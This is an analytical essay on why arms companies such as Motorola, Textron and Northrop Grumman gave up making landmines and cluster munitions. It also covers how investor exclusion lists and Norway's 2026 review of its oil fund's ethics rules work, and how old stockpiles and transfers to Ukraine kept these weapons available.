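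Motorola's promise was heavily qualified because its components had so many uses. Manufacturers could also put them into pagers or refrigerators, and often bought them through distributors. Vishay, another electronics company on the list, argued that such a promise would be pointless because it often knew neither who the final customer was nor what the components were for. Human Rights Watch doubted this, because several firms that had claimed not to know changed their account after checking their own files. But nobody outside Motorola could check how well its policy worked.

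Motorola's decision was a refusal because it kept making the chips but withheld them from one use. Plastic Products, a small Minnesota company, came closer to a producer exit. Its president wrote that the company would stop moulding mine parts and return the tooling to its customer, Accudyne. The company would have had to get the tools back to resume production.

*Electronic Engineering Times*, a trade paper, praised Motorola for refusing to supply products that neither the United States nor the United Nations had banned. It also predicted that critics would accuse the company of appointing itself the judge of its customers' morals.

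### Who renounced mines and who would not

By April 1997, 17 of the 47 companies had renounced any future part in making anti-personnel mines, 17 had declined in writing to do so, and 13 had not replied in writing.

Several of the companies that agreed copied Motorola's sentence almost word for word, and one simply endorsed "the new Motorola policy". This resembles Finnemore and Sikkink's norm cascade on a small scale. Copying also made the promise easier to make, because a small supplier could sign a text that a much larger company's lawyers had already approved.

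In August 1996 Dyno Nobel, an explosives company in Utah, reserved the right to supply mine components again in "unforeseeable and demonstrably legitimate" circumstances. The Norwegian state owned most of its parent company, and Norway had banned mine production at home. Norwegian journalists asked the government whether it would let an American subsidiary get around the ban. Within days, this pressure led Dyno Nobel to promise unconditionally that it would not supply mine components.

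The largest defence contractors mostly held out. Their replies differed a good deal:

- **General Electric** wrote that it knew of no active contracts and no "current direct sales" to mine makers. It would not discuss the past or the future. Tecnovar, an Italian company, had told Human Rights Watch that General Electric supplied it with enough plastic and rubber for 1.6 million anti-personnel mines between 1979 and 1993.
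- **Raytheon** had been a minor supplier of transistors and had since sold that business. It nevertheless declined to sign, saying it was "generally our practice not to broadly and formally renounce participation in businesses".
- **Alliant Techsystems** defended the product. Its chief executive, Richard Schwartz, praised the campaign but called it "irresponsible" to suggest that companies like Alliant had contributed to the landmine problem. Alliant's mines destroyed themselves after a set time, and Schwartz thought campaigners should go after governments that broke international law.

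AAI, a Maryland firm that had made equipment for dispensing mines, wrote to Human Rights Watch that it did not make mines and did not intend to. When Human Rights Watch thanked it and offered to list it among the companies renouncing mines, AAI asked to be left off the list.

The pressure persuaded few more companies after publication. Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* gives a later total of 19 companies that had renounced mines in 1996 and 1997. In April 2000 the organisation wrote again to 27 companies that had not, and only one, Quantic Industries, changed its position. Three letters came back undelivered, apparently because the companies had closed.

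### What renouncing mines cost

Most of these companies lost very little money by making the promise. In October 1994, almost two years before Motorola's pledge, the Pentagon had told a member of Congress that it planned no purchases of anti-personnel mines through 2004. The last big contracts replaced mines that American forces had used in the 1991 Gulf War, and Human Rights Watch believed that production ended when those contracts did, in November 1996. The military had about 14 million anti-personnel mines in stock, ten million of them the modern self-destructing kind. Even before production ended, mine work did not seem to bring in a significant share of any company's income.

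The companies gave up possible future orders, which are hard to value. Alliant was the only one to lobby vigorously against the American moratorium on mine exports, and in 1993 it claimed the moratorium could cost US producers $500 million to $650 million in foreign sales. That estimate looks high, given that five countries that bought American scatterable mines between 1985 and 1992 had spent at least $24.7 million on them. In any case, the moratorium had already closed the foreign market by the time Motorola acted.

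A few suppliers may have given up actual business. Plastic Products wrote its letter in September 1996, when Accudyne was still its customer and the last contracts were unfinished. How much work remained is unknown.

Thirty companies did not make the promise, even though it seemed to require little of them. Some probably feared lawsuits or did not want to invite another campaign, and CAPCO, a Colorado supplier, wrote that it would go on supporting whatever mines the government considered necessary. Firms that depended on military orders had reason to avoid publicly judging their main customer. That reason does not explain General Electric's refusal well, because it was the world's largest company but ranked only 96th among US defence contractors. Still, so many refusals suggest that even a promise about an idle business had some drawback for the company making it, so the 17 promises are some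 evidence of stigma.

The companies' refusals to make landmines provide almost no evidence that industry can deny a military a weapon. The Army already had millions of mines and no plans to buy more, so the refusals did not deprive it of anything. Human Rights Watch asked competitors not to take over the production these companies gave up, but competitors had no reason to do so.

### Singapore Technologies Engineering

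Investors were paying much more attention by the time companies began to leave the cluster munitions business after the 2008 treaty. Singapore Technologies Engineering (ST Engineering), a government-linked arms maker, had produced anti-personnel mines and artillery shells containing 64 submunitions each. Singapore has not joined the treaty banning either weapon. In November 2015, ST Engineering announced that it no longer designed, made or sold anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions or their key components. Its chief executive explained the decision in a letter to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and mentioned frequent questions from investors, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Singapore Technologies Engineering stops production of cluster munitions*.

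This evidence is unusually direct, since companies rarely tell campaign groups that investors' questions influenced them. ST Engineering also quickly got something in return. In December, Norway's Council on Ethics, which advises the country's sovereign wealth fund, recommended lifting the fund's ban on the company's shares after checking that the statement covered every subsidiary (Etikkrådet, *Tilrådning om å oppheve utelukkelsen av selskapet Singapore Technologies Engineering Ltd*, 2015).

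But the fund had excluded the company over landmines since 2002, and for thirteen years that alone did not persuade it to leave the business. Its market had also shrunk. Singapore had stopped exports of cluster munitions in November 2008, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After Voting on Resolution L.49.Rev.1* (2015). In 2010 the company told campaigners that it made neither weapon for export, as Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* notes. That left Singapore's own forces as the obvious customer, and officials would not reveal whether the mine production lines were running. Investors' questions may have led the company to stop production, or they may have led it to announce that it had already stopped.

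### Textron and the war in Yemen

Textron was the last American company to make complete cluster munitions. It made the CBU-105, the sensor-guided bomb that fails the treaty's five criteria. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, the US government last budgeted money for new cluster munitions in 2007, and all American production after that was for foreign buyers. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) lists announced sales to India, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

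American law allowed these sales only if no more than 1 per cent of the submunitions failed to explode and the buyer agreed not to use the weapon where civilians were known to be present. The CBU-105 was the only cluster munition that the government considered reliable enough to export.

Saudi Arabia and its allies began bombing Yemen in March 2015. Human Rights Watch's *US stop providing cluster munitions* (2016) describes how researchers found remains of CBU-105 cluster bombs from at least six airstrikes. Some of the bombs had hit in or near civilian areas, and some of the warheads had failed to separate or explode. Saudi Arabia admitted using the weapon once, against armoured vehicles, but the researchers found no damaged armoured vehicles at the sites they documented. After a strike near a cement factory on 15 February 2016, they photographed a casing whose markings showed that Textron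 had made it in Massachusetts in July 2012.

The evidence from Yemen soon drew attention in Providence, Textron's home town. Bob Plain, a local reporter, began asking the company about the weapon, and activists started demonstrating outside its headquarters. More than 3,000 people signed a petition. In April 2016 police arrested three activists who had chained themselves to the front doors. Scott Donnelly, Textron's chief executive, replied in the local newspaper that protesters were confusing the CBU-105 with older, much less reliable weapons, according to Mills in *Protesters picket Textron in Wilmington over cluster-bomb production*. Quakers had already held monthly services outside the company's Massachusetts plant for six years without any visible effect.

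On 27 May 2016 *Foreign Policy* reported that the White House had suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. On 16 June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against writing the suspension into law.

Textron announced on 30 August that it would stop making the CBU-105. In its *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to the US securities regulator, the company attributed the decision to "reduced orders" and said that foreign sales needed approval from the executive branch and Congress, which the "current political environment" had made hard to get. The notice also estimated charges of $110 million to $140 million, but these covered a reorganisation of the whole group, so they do not show what ending production of the weapon cost. A spokesman still called the CBU-105 smart, reliable and lawful, according to Business Standard's *Last US cluster bomb maker to cease production*. In July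 2017 Donnelly told investors that the company had completed its final delivery.

In *Statement during the Open Society Foundations' Event*, a speech for the Cluster Munition Coalition, Wareham credits Textron's exit to years of combined pressure and to the treaty, "even if Textron will never admit it". The treaty did not bind Textron or its government, but it had helped turn each use of the weapon in Yemen into international news. Most plausibly, campaigners influenced Textron mainly through its customers. Their evidence suggested that a buyer had broken the export conditions, and the government stopped the deliveries, although they did not convince Donnelly that the bomb was wrong.

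This explanation has gaps. The suspension applied only to Saudi Arabia, whose order for 1,300 bombs was due for completion by the end of 2015 anyway. US officials would not say how many had arrived. Orders might have stopped even without the war, because few armies outside the treaty wanted such an expensive weapon and could get American approval to buy it. The securities notice did not distinguish between a lack of interest among buyers and a lack of permission to sell.

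Investors may have mattered too. Barclays analyst Carter Copeland wrote after the announcement that the weapon had limited the "ownability" of Textron's shares among foreign funds and that dropping it could attract European buyers, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Last US cluster bomb maker ending production*. Conn (2016), in *Success for Cluster Munitions Divestment*, cites PAX's view that investor pressure probably affected the decision. But Copeland described a benefit of the exit and did not claim to know the board's motives. Textron also still had many shareholders and lenders, since PAX had just counted 49 institutions with $12.4 billion invested in it.

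### Orbital ATK and Northrop Grumman

Orbital ATK made the rocket motor for Textron's bomb. It was the successor to Alliant Techsystems, which had defended its landmines in 1996. Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* reports that Orbital ATK wrote to PAX in 2017 that it had ended production and had delivered its last motors to Textron in 2016. Orbital ATK also told investors, which suggests that it saw some advantage in being publicly out of the business. But Textron had already decided to stop, so the motor had no buyer left.

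Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK in June 2018 and inherited a contract to test parts from the Air Force's stored CBU-87 cluster bombs. The company argued that the parts it tested permanently left the stockpile. Stop Explosive Investments agreed that the testing was not production but objected that the Air Force learned from the results how well its remaining bombs would work, which could count as the kind of assistance the treaty bans.

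In January 2021 Northrop Grumman's chief executive, Kathy Warden, told investors that the company would leave its cluster munitions contract by the end of the year. She said that even supporting work on these weapons concerned investors, and that the company wanted to be thoughtful about human rights, according to Defense One's *Northrop Grumman Says It Will Walk Away From Cluster Bomb Contract* (2021). Human Rights Watch's *Northrop Grumman Move Shows Weapon's Stigma is Spreading* (2021) treats the decision as a sign that disapproval was growing even in countries outside the treaty banning cluster munitions. That seems right, because Northrop Grumman was giving up paid work on a weapon it had never made. But Warden also called it "one small contract" and expected no significant changes to the rest of the business.

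### Sorting the exits by cause

| Company | What it gave up | Orders at the time | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola and the other firms that renounced mines | Sales of parts for mines | Last contracts ending, no more planned | Reputation, at little cost |
| ST Engineering | Mines and cluster shells | No exports, domestic orders unknown | Investor pressure, perhaps with weak demand |
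| Textron | The CBU-105 | Falling, with Saudi deliveries suspended | Blocked sales and weak demand |
| Orbital ATK | Rocket motors for the CBU-105 | None after Textron stopped | No demand |
| Northrop Grumman | Tests on stored bombs | Contract still running | Investor pressure and reputation |

Falling demand is the easiest cause to document, because governments publish budgets and notices of arms sales. But stigma can itself reduce demand. Orders for the CBU-105 may have fallen partly because governments did not want to be seen buying it. This is hard to confirm because defence ministries seldom explain purchases they did not make.

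There is also clear evidence for the role of blocked sales. The dates in Textron's case are consistent with it, and the company itself linked its decision to the loss of approvals. It is unknown how many sales the government would have refused if Textron had kept trying.

The effect of reputation is harder to judge because campaigners and companies both have reasons to slant their accounts. Campaigners want credit for a success, whereas a defence contractor may prefer to blame the market, which offends neither the Pentagon nor its own engineers. The best test is whether a company gives up work that somebody still wants to pay for. Northrop Grumman did, and Plastic Products probably did too, but both gave up only small amounts of business.

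Investors mostly ask their questions in private meetings, so outsiders learn of them only when an executive mentions them, as happened at ST Engineering and Northrop Grumman. Neither company disclosed whether any shareholder had threatened to sell. PAX's list of companies that stopped production is also a poor measure of investor pressure. Stop Explosive Investments' *Arms companies that have ceased the production of cluster munitions* names six that stopped between 2009 and 2018, including Lockheed Martin and Turkey's Roketsan. But the campaign tracked only producers in which it had found investments, and it could drop a company after finding none. It therefore largely missed state-owned factories without outside shareholders. Some production elsewhere also moved later to other firms.

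### Did companies lead or follow governments?

Companies usually withdrew after a government had reduced the market but before it had banned production. The United States suspended mine exports in 1992, and President Clinton promised to lead a worldwide effort against the mines in May 1996, two months before Motorola's pledge. The country did not ban production until 2014. ST Engineering left seven years after Singapore stopped exports, and Textron left three months after the Saudi suspension. Only Dyno Nobel was clearly responding to a production ban, that of its Norwegian owner. Northrop Grumman, by contrast, acted after the Pentagon had loosened American policy by dropping its 1 per cent deadline in 2017.

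There is less evidence that the exits changed later policy. In December 1996 Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the mine export moratorium, said that companies like Motorola could become "a potent force for a ban". Nine months later the Clinton administration still refused to accept the Ottawa treaty. When Textron left in 2016, campaigners hoped that Congress and the president would permanently end American production of cluster munitions, but they did not.

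One small piece of evidence suggests that a company's lobbying changes after it leaves a business. In March 2018, after its last deliveries to Textron, Orbital ATK sponsored a report in which the Government Business Council argued that relying on cluster munitions exposed the US military to an international backlash and held back its technology. Orbital ATK presumably hoped to sell replacements. Twenty-five years earlier, as Alliant, the company had lobbied to keep selling mines abroad.

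## How investor exclusion lists work and what they change

When ST Engineering and Northrop Grumman stopped working on cluster munitions, both mentioned investors. Campaigners had spent years persuading banks and pension funds to avoid such companies. Much of their case rested on the ban on assistance in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which they argued covers lending to a manufacturer.

### From a ban on assistance to a ban on investment

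The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not mention investment, but Article 1(1)(c) forbids members to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty bans. The Monitor's *Interpretative Issues and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012) lists investment among the questions on which members still needed to state their views. The ICRC later took the position that investment "may be included as prohibited conduct", according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Norway's Ethical Recommendations*.

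The case for the broad reading is that a factory cannot run without capital and a lender can easily find out what the factory makes. Critics object that the link between investor and weapon is indirect. Someone who buys an existing share pays its previous owner, not the manufacturer. A loan to a conglomerate such as Textron, which also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, may pay for something harmless. British ministers said in 2009 that financing production directly would be a crime but financing it indirectly would not.

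Belgium banned investment in producers of cluster munitions in March 2007, more than a year before governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to PAX's *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions* (2018). By the end of 2009, Australia, Denmark, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were considering parliamentary action, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Ban Investment in Cluster Munitions* (2009). Of these five, only New Zealand and Switzerland are among the ten countries that PAX (2017) listed as having such laws, along with Belgium, Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Samoa and Spain. The convention's *States Parties with specific implementation law for CCM* lists twelve countries, including Afghanistan, or about a tenth of the convention's members. Another 28 had said by 2016 that they considered such investment prohibited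 but had not passed a law, according to PAX's *World's leading financial institutions in Hall of Shame* (2016).

Luxembourg and Ireland matter more than their size suggests, because a large part of Europe's investment funds are legally based there. But the laws differ in scope. The Dutch law, in force since 2013, exempts funds that follow an index in which the producers make up less than 5 per cent, and practically every broad index meets that condition. PAX also warned that such laws are ineffective unless somebody monitors compliance.

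### Naming the producers

A bank that wants to obey such a law, or just to avoid embarrassment, has to know which companies to avoid. From 2009 to 2018 its best public source was a report by PAX, which produced the first edition with the Belgian group FairFin. The researchers identified companies that made cluster munitions and then looked for every kind of financing those companies had received. They published the names of the financiers in a "Hall of Shame" and also credited institutions that had stopped investing. Stop Explosive Investments counts nine editions, of which the last three give these totals:

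| Edition | Producers | Financial institutions | Total investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7 | 158 | More than $28 billion |
| 2017 | 6 | 166 | $31 billion |
| 2018 | 7 | 88 | $8.7 billion |

Textron accounted for well over a third of the 2016 total, with about $12.4 billion from 49 institutions, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*. That was roughly the company's entire stock market value. The figure could be so high because PAX counted all kinds of financing for the producer over several years, whatever the money paid for. It indicates how many institutions had ties to a maker of cluster bombs, but gives little indication of how much they spent on the bombs.

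Alongside the fall from $31 billion to $8.7 billion, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions 2018 report shows marked decrease* (2018) reports that two manufacturers had completely ended production and that 110 institutions now publicly excluded producers. Much of the decline probably reflects the departure of the American companies, because when a large producer quits, its investors drop out of the total even if they have sold no shares. The number of institutions with exclusion policies is better evidence that investors themselves had changed.

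Norway's Council on Ethics has had more influence than any campaign group because a very large fund has usually acted on its advice. The Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's petroleum income in more than 7,000 companies. Its rules exclude companies that make weapons, or key components of weapons, that "through their normal use violate fundamental humanitarian ...", including mines and cluster munitions. The Council investigates companies and has traditionally recommended what to do about them. Norges Bank, the central bank, runs the fund, makes the decisions and publishes its reasons. According to the Norwegian government, an excluded company also leaves the index used to measure the fund's performance, so the fund's managers do not look worse if the company's shares rise.

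Other investors copy this work. KLP's *Decision to exclude companies* explains that KLP, which manages Norwegian municipal pensions, uses a weapons criterion that corresponds to the state fund's and relies on the Council's understanding of a key component. The British pension manager LPPI compiles its own list from company reports and the work of reputable campaign groups, and updates it every quarter. It adds side letters to outside managers' contracts that require them to apply the list (LPPI's *Responsible Investment Policy Annex on Controversial Weapons* (2026)). The University of Edinburgh takes its definition from Sustainalytics, a commercial ratings firm. A few researchers can therefore influence decisions at institutions that have never investigated an arms maker themselves.

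A company on an exclusion list can stop making the weapon, dispute the finding, or ignore it. State-owned companies have the least reason to respond. For example, PAX found no financial links with the state-owned Israeli manufacturer IMI Systems, so there were no investors it could pressure. When the publicly traded company Elbit Systems was about to buy IMI in 2018, PAX (2018) called on Elbit's shareholders to sell unless Elbit promised to end production of the weapon.

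### What exclusion does to the cost of capital

Selling a company's shares takes no cash from the company. It can hurt the company financially only by lowering the share price, which raises the return that new investors require and makes raising money more expensive.

A simple model shows how large this effect should be. Suppose that investors who hold a share *d* of all wealth refuse to own a stock, and that the stock makes up a fraction *w* of the market. The remaining investors must then hold all of it, so it takes up *w*/(1−*d*) of their portfolios instead of *w*. This exposes them to more of the stock's own ups and downs, and they want compensation. The required return rises by roughly

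γ · σ² · *w* · *d*/(1−*d*)

where γ measures how strongly investors dislike risk and σ² is the variance of the stock's own return.

If γ is 3, σ² is 0.09 (yearly swings of about 30 per cent) and *w* is 0.0003, a plausible weight for a mid-sized company, then exclusion by investors with a fifth of all wealth raises the company's required return by 3 × 0.09 × 0.0003 × 0.25, or about 0.2 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a company worth $10 billion would face an extra cost of about $200,000 a year. The Norwegian fund, which held about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares in 2020, would by itself add about a hundredth of a basis point. To raise the required return by one percentage point, investors with more than 99 per cent of all wealth would have to exclude the company.

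The effect is so small because the stock was a tiny part of everyone's portfolio, and other investors need little inducement to hold slightly more of it. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen reach a similar conclusion in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimating that exclusion by socially conscious investors changes the cost of capital by less than a basis point, too little to affect what companies build. They also found only small effects when companies joined or left a leading American index of responsible companies. In their model, which excludes many companies at once, socially conscious investors would need to hold more than 80 per cent of all wealth to change the cost of capital by a percentage point.

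Other economists have found far larger effects. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk showed in 2009 that American alcohol, tobacco and gambling stocks had returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable stocks, and attributed the difference to investors avoiding them. Olivier David Zerbib, using a model that allows for exclusion, estimated that it raised such stocks' annual returns by 2.79 percentage points. One reason the simple formula might be wrong is that it assumes the remaining investors readily buy whatever the others sell. Index funds do not, and many other shareholders rarely adjust their holdings.

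But the high returns on these stocks have other possible explanations. Tobacco companies faced the risk of ruinous lawsuits, and investors would want higher returns for that risk even without exclusion. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi found in 2017 that the extra return disappeared once they accounted for how profitable the companies were and how little they invested. The higher estimates also fit poorly with how weapons companies have behaved. At 2.79 percentage points, exclusion would cost a company worth $10 billion about $280 million a year, and hardly any board would pay that to keep one small product line. Yet ST Engineering stayed in the business for thirteen years after Norway excluded it. The low estimates are more believable for a single weapon at a diversified company.

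### Naming, lending and access to managers

Defenders of exclusion lists can accept this arithmetic and still think the lists work through stigma, which does not depend on the share price. The lists are public, so journalists, customers and job applicants can read them. Suzanne Oosterwijk of PAX said that exclusions signal to companies that "they are not acceptable business partners" while they make cluster munitions. This requires the excluder to be respectable and its reasons to be public, so a decision by the Norwegian fund carries more weight than one by a small ethical bank.

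Losing bank loans may also affect a company more than having investors sell its shares. Anyone can buy the shares a pension fund sells, but a company often borrows from a few banks that know its business, and it may struggle to replace them. In a study of banks that stopped financing coal, Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that companies dependent on those banks borrowed less and became more likely to close power plants. We lack comparable evidence for munitions makers. Coal companies also had whole power stations to finance, whereas a large defence contractor can issue bonds and spend the money as it likes.

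The prospect of exclusion also gives investors access to executives. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2020* (2021) explains that the council discusses its findings with a company before it makes a recommendation, and that a company can avoid exclusion by changing its behaviour in time. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that investors would do better to keep their shares and vote. They have a point, since investors who sell lose their vote. But the two methods can reinforce each other, because managers have more reason to listen to a shareholder who might publicly sell. An investor that has excluded a company can also offer to invest again, as the Norwegian fund did with ST Engineering.

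The evidence, mainly remarks by a few executives, fits this account reasonably well. The account would also explain why campaigners have had more success with small product lines than with a company's main business, since embarrassment can outweigh a minor contract but probably not the company's largest source of income.

### The return to defence shares

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made many European investors reconsider their exclusions. KPA Pension, a Swedish fund for municipal employees with more than two million customers, used to exclude the whole defence industry. In IPE's *Defence companies are booming, making it harder for investors to justify exclusions*, its head of business, Johan Sjöström, said this position was "becoming increasingly out of step with peers" and that clients' views had changed since the invasion. KPA dropped the blanket exclusion after a couple of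 years of discussion but still excludes makers of controversial weapons. A reading list from PRI, a UN-supported investor network, includes papers on investing in defence that the asset managers Robeco, Candriam and Mirova published in the first half of 2025.

The European Commission also narrowed the term "controversial weapons" in June 2025. Its guidance on sustainable finance now limits the term to weapons prohibited by treaties that most EU members have joined: anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. That leaves out nuclear weapons, depleted uranium and white phosphorus, which Sustainalytics had counted as controversial. Exclusions of landmines and cluster munitions have so far survived the change in attitudes because treaties ban those weapons. Exclusions weakened where investors had gone further than most European governments.

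Some investors now treat arms producers differently depending on location. According to European Pensions' *AkademikerPension excludes four arms manufacturers*, the Danish fund AkademikerPension excludes makers of essential parts for nuclear weapons only if those weapons are outside the EU, and it dropped three Chinese companies and one American company on that basis.

### Norway reopens its rules

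The biggest change may come in Norway. In August 2025, during an election campaign, the newspaper *Aftenposten* revealed that the Oil Fund owned shares in a company that maintained bombers used in Gaza. On 25 August the fund announced that it had sold its shares in five Israeli companies and in Caterpillar, an American manufacturer whose bulldozers Israel had used to demolish homes there. American officials objected at once (Wergeland and Lydersen, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, 2026). That autumn the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, ordered a review of the ethical rules and barred the Council from recommending exclusions until it was finished. Cecilie Hellestveit, a member of the Council, resigned.

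The left had wanted the fund to sell more Israeli shares, but the review had a different purpose. Its mandate warned that barring the fund from the world's largest companies would make it harder to keep it a global index fund. *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*, a report by LO, Norway's largest trade union confederation, says a central concern was that the fund might have to exclude big technology companies. In March 2026 the government added in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* that other countries might see the fund's decisions as Norwegian foreign policy and react to them.

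The committee, under the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) lists these proposals:

- Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that failed.
- The Council would go on assessing companies but would no longer recommend what the bank should do about them.
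- The fund could buy makers of nuclear weapons based in nuclear states that are allied with Norway and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in effect means the United States, Britain and France.
- The bank would continue to publish the names of excluded companies and its reasons.

The committee would also allow financial considerations to outweigh ethical ones, Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*.

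Gjedrem defended the nuclear exception on ethical grounds, saying "We therefore believe it is ethical to produce nuclear weapons" as long as production stays within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that a NATO member's fund could not invest in the companies that make NATO's deterrent credible. His argument has some logic, since Norway relies on those weapons for its defence. But the old rule applied to nuclear weapons regardless of who owned them. The new one would depend on the owner, and a stigma that applies only to rivals' weapons is much weaker. The exception does not cover landmines or cluster munitions.

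These are still proposals. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the government would hold a consultation before making its own proposal, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The right-wing Progress Party was the only party that clearly welcomed the committee's approach. The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the minority Labour government needs for its budget, oppose the nuclear exception. The Council still could not recommend exclusions when the committee reported.

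### Who excludes autonomous weapons

No major investor appears to exclude companies specifically for making autonomous weapons. Investors that avoid the whole arms industry exclude some of these companies, but this does not set a standard for autonomy in weapons.

Norway came closest to excluding autonomous weapons. In June 2020 an earlier government committee proposed adding "lethal autonomous weapons" to the fund's exclusion list. It described them as weapons in which "meaningful human control" does not directly govern the decision to use force, and objected that they erode accountability, as BloombergQuint reported in *Norway's $1 Trillion Fund Should Deepen Weapons Ban, Panel Says*. The Council on Ethics endorsed the proposal. PAX had suggested going further by testing every kind of weapon for meaningful human control.

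The government said no in April 2021. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Strengthening of the ethical framework for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2021), it agreed that these weapons were fundamentally problematic but chose to wait because there was no clear definition and the committee had found that nobody was using them yet. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2021* (2022) notes that Parliament asked for an update the following spring. The government returned to the subject in a 2024 white paper. Autonomous weapons are absent from the main proposals of the 2026 committee that NHH describes.

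Russia's V2U drone has since weakened the second reason, but the first still stands. It also creates a deadlock, because investors are waiting for governments to agree on a definition while campaigners hope investors will help push governments towards one. Belgium broke a similar deadlock by acting before the cluster munitions treaty, but that case was easier because everyone could already recognise a cluster bomb, and ratings firms cannot see a drone's software settings.

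Two letters to the 2026 committee show how broadly or narrowly "autonomous weapons" can be defined. The Norwegian Red Cross (Røde Kors) focused on weapons that leave decisions about killing to machines. It cited the Martens clause, an old principle of the laws of war under which people are protected by principles of humanity and public conscience even where no treaty applies. A joint letter published by the Church of Norway (Den norske kirke) gave Israel's Lavender system as an example of autonomous weapons in use. Lavender identified people as possible targets, but officers reportedly approved the strikes, so it would not count under the Pentagon's definition.

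Commercial screens can also omit autonomous weapons. The Sustainalytics definition that the University of Edinburgh uses has no entry for them, and a university working group considered whether to add one (University of Edinburgh's *Summary Report from the Short Life Working Group on Definition of Armaments* (2024)).

### What it would take to exclude a technology giant

Drone makers would be easier to put on an exclusion list than software suppliers. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* argues that much of the software that could make weapons autonomous comes from companies that sell mostly to civilians, and that pension funds already have a stake in military AI through these companies.

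The Norwegian rules would make it difficult to exclude such a company because of its product. The Council has not treated making a product with several uses as grounds for exclusion just because one use is in nuclear weapons. The 2020 committee wanted to keep that practice, with possible exceptions if such products became more common. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose AI model or cloud service would not be a key component of an autonomous weapon, though targeting software written for a particular drone probably would be.

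The alternative is to judge the company's conduct, as the fund did with Caterpillar. Bulldozers have a wide range of uses, and the fund objected to how Israel used them and to Caterpillar's contribution. This approach requires evidence about particular military operations, which is harder to get for software than for bulldozers. It also led directly to the American protest and the review.

The financial risk would also be much larger. Suppose a technology company makes up 4 per cent of the global index and its return typically differs from the market's by 25 percentage points a year. If a fund excludes the company and spreads the money across the rest of the index, the fund's return will typically be about one percentage point above or below the index's each year. That is roughly $10 billion on every $1 trillion of shares. For a company with a weight of 0.03 per cent, the same calculation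 gives less than $100 million. If the company were also removed from the fund's official benchmark, the gap would not appear in the managers' results, but Norway would still gain or lose the money.

Exclusion would also put more pressure on the company. With *w* at 0.04 and the other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives a rise of 27 basis points in the required return, more than a hundred times the effect on the mid-sized company. But investors with a fifth of the world's wealth would have to give up one of their largest holdings. An index fund could more easily keep the shares and ask the company to restrict military uses in its contracts.

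## How holdout states and firms kept the weapons available

Campaigners could pressure Textron and Northrop Grumman because their shareholders might object to cluster munitions. They had much less influence over governments that owned factories or had already stockpiled millions of shells. These holdouts became far more important after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both armies fired cluster munitions, the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells and later mines, and five European states left the Mine Ban Treaty. One of the five, Lithuania, had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

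### Old stocks

*Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the campaigners' annual survey, estimates that 94 countries held cluster munitions containing more than a billion submunitions before the campaign for a ban. Treaty members have destroyed 179 million of those submunitions, less than a fifth. The United States told other governments in 2011 that it had more than six million cluster munitions, about four times as many as all treaty members combined have destroyed.

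Stocks like these weaken the effect of a producer's exit because shells stay usable for decades. Some of the shells Ukraine fired had American factory markings from the 1980s and 1990s. Textron's exit in 2016 did not affect them, and investors could not exclude a weapon that an army already owned.

### American transfers to Ukraine

Congress banned nearly all exports of cluster munitions for one year in December 2007 and made the ban permanent in 2009, according to Common Dreams' *Middle East and North Africa US Cuts Cluster Bomb Supply* (2009). President Biden used a national security waiver to get around the ban, saying Ukraine was running out of ammunition. His administration announced the first transfer on 7 July 2023 and six more by October 2024.

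The transfers included two types of artillery shell, carrying 72 and 88 submunitions, and two versions of the ATACMS ballistic missile, carrying 950 and 300. Washington did not disclose how many it sent. Pentagon officials said that fewer than 2.35 per cent of the shells' submunitions failed to explode, but they classified the test data. ICBL-CMC cites older figures of 6 to 14 per cent for the same submunitions. A shell with 72 submunitions would leave one or two duds at the Pentagon's rate and four to ten at the older rates.

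Some of the shells came from an American depot at Miesau in Germany and crossed German territory on their way to Ukraine. Germany belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention does not mention transit, and its members disagree about whether allowing it counts as assistance.

Ukraine's defence minister promised in 2023 not to fire the American munitions into cities or onto Russian territory, and to record where they were used. Ukraine may not have kept the promise about Russian territory. In August 2024, Ukrainian special forces posted a video that appears to show a cluster munition strike in Russia's Kursk region.

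Leaders of more than 22 countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany, expressed concern about the American decision, but the transfers continued. In July 2025 the House Armed Services Committee voted 42 to 15 against a proposal to cut off funding for such exports.

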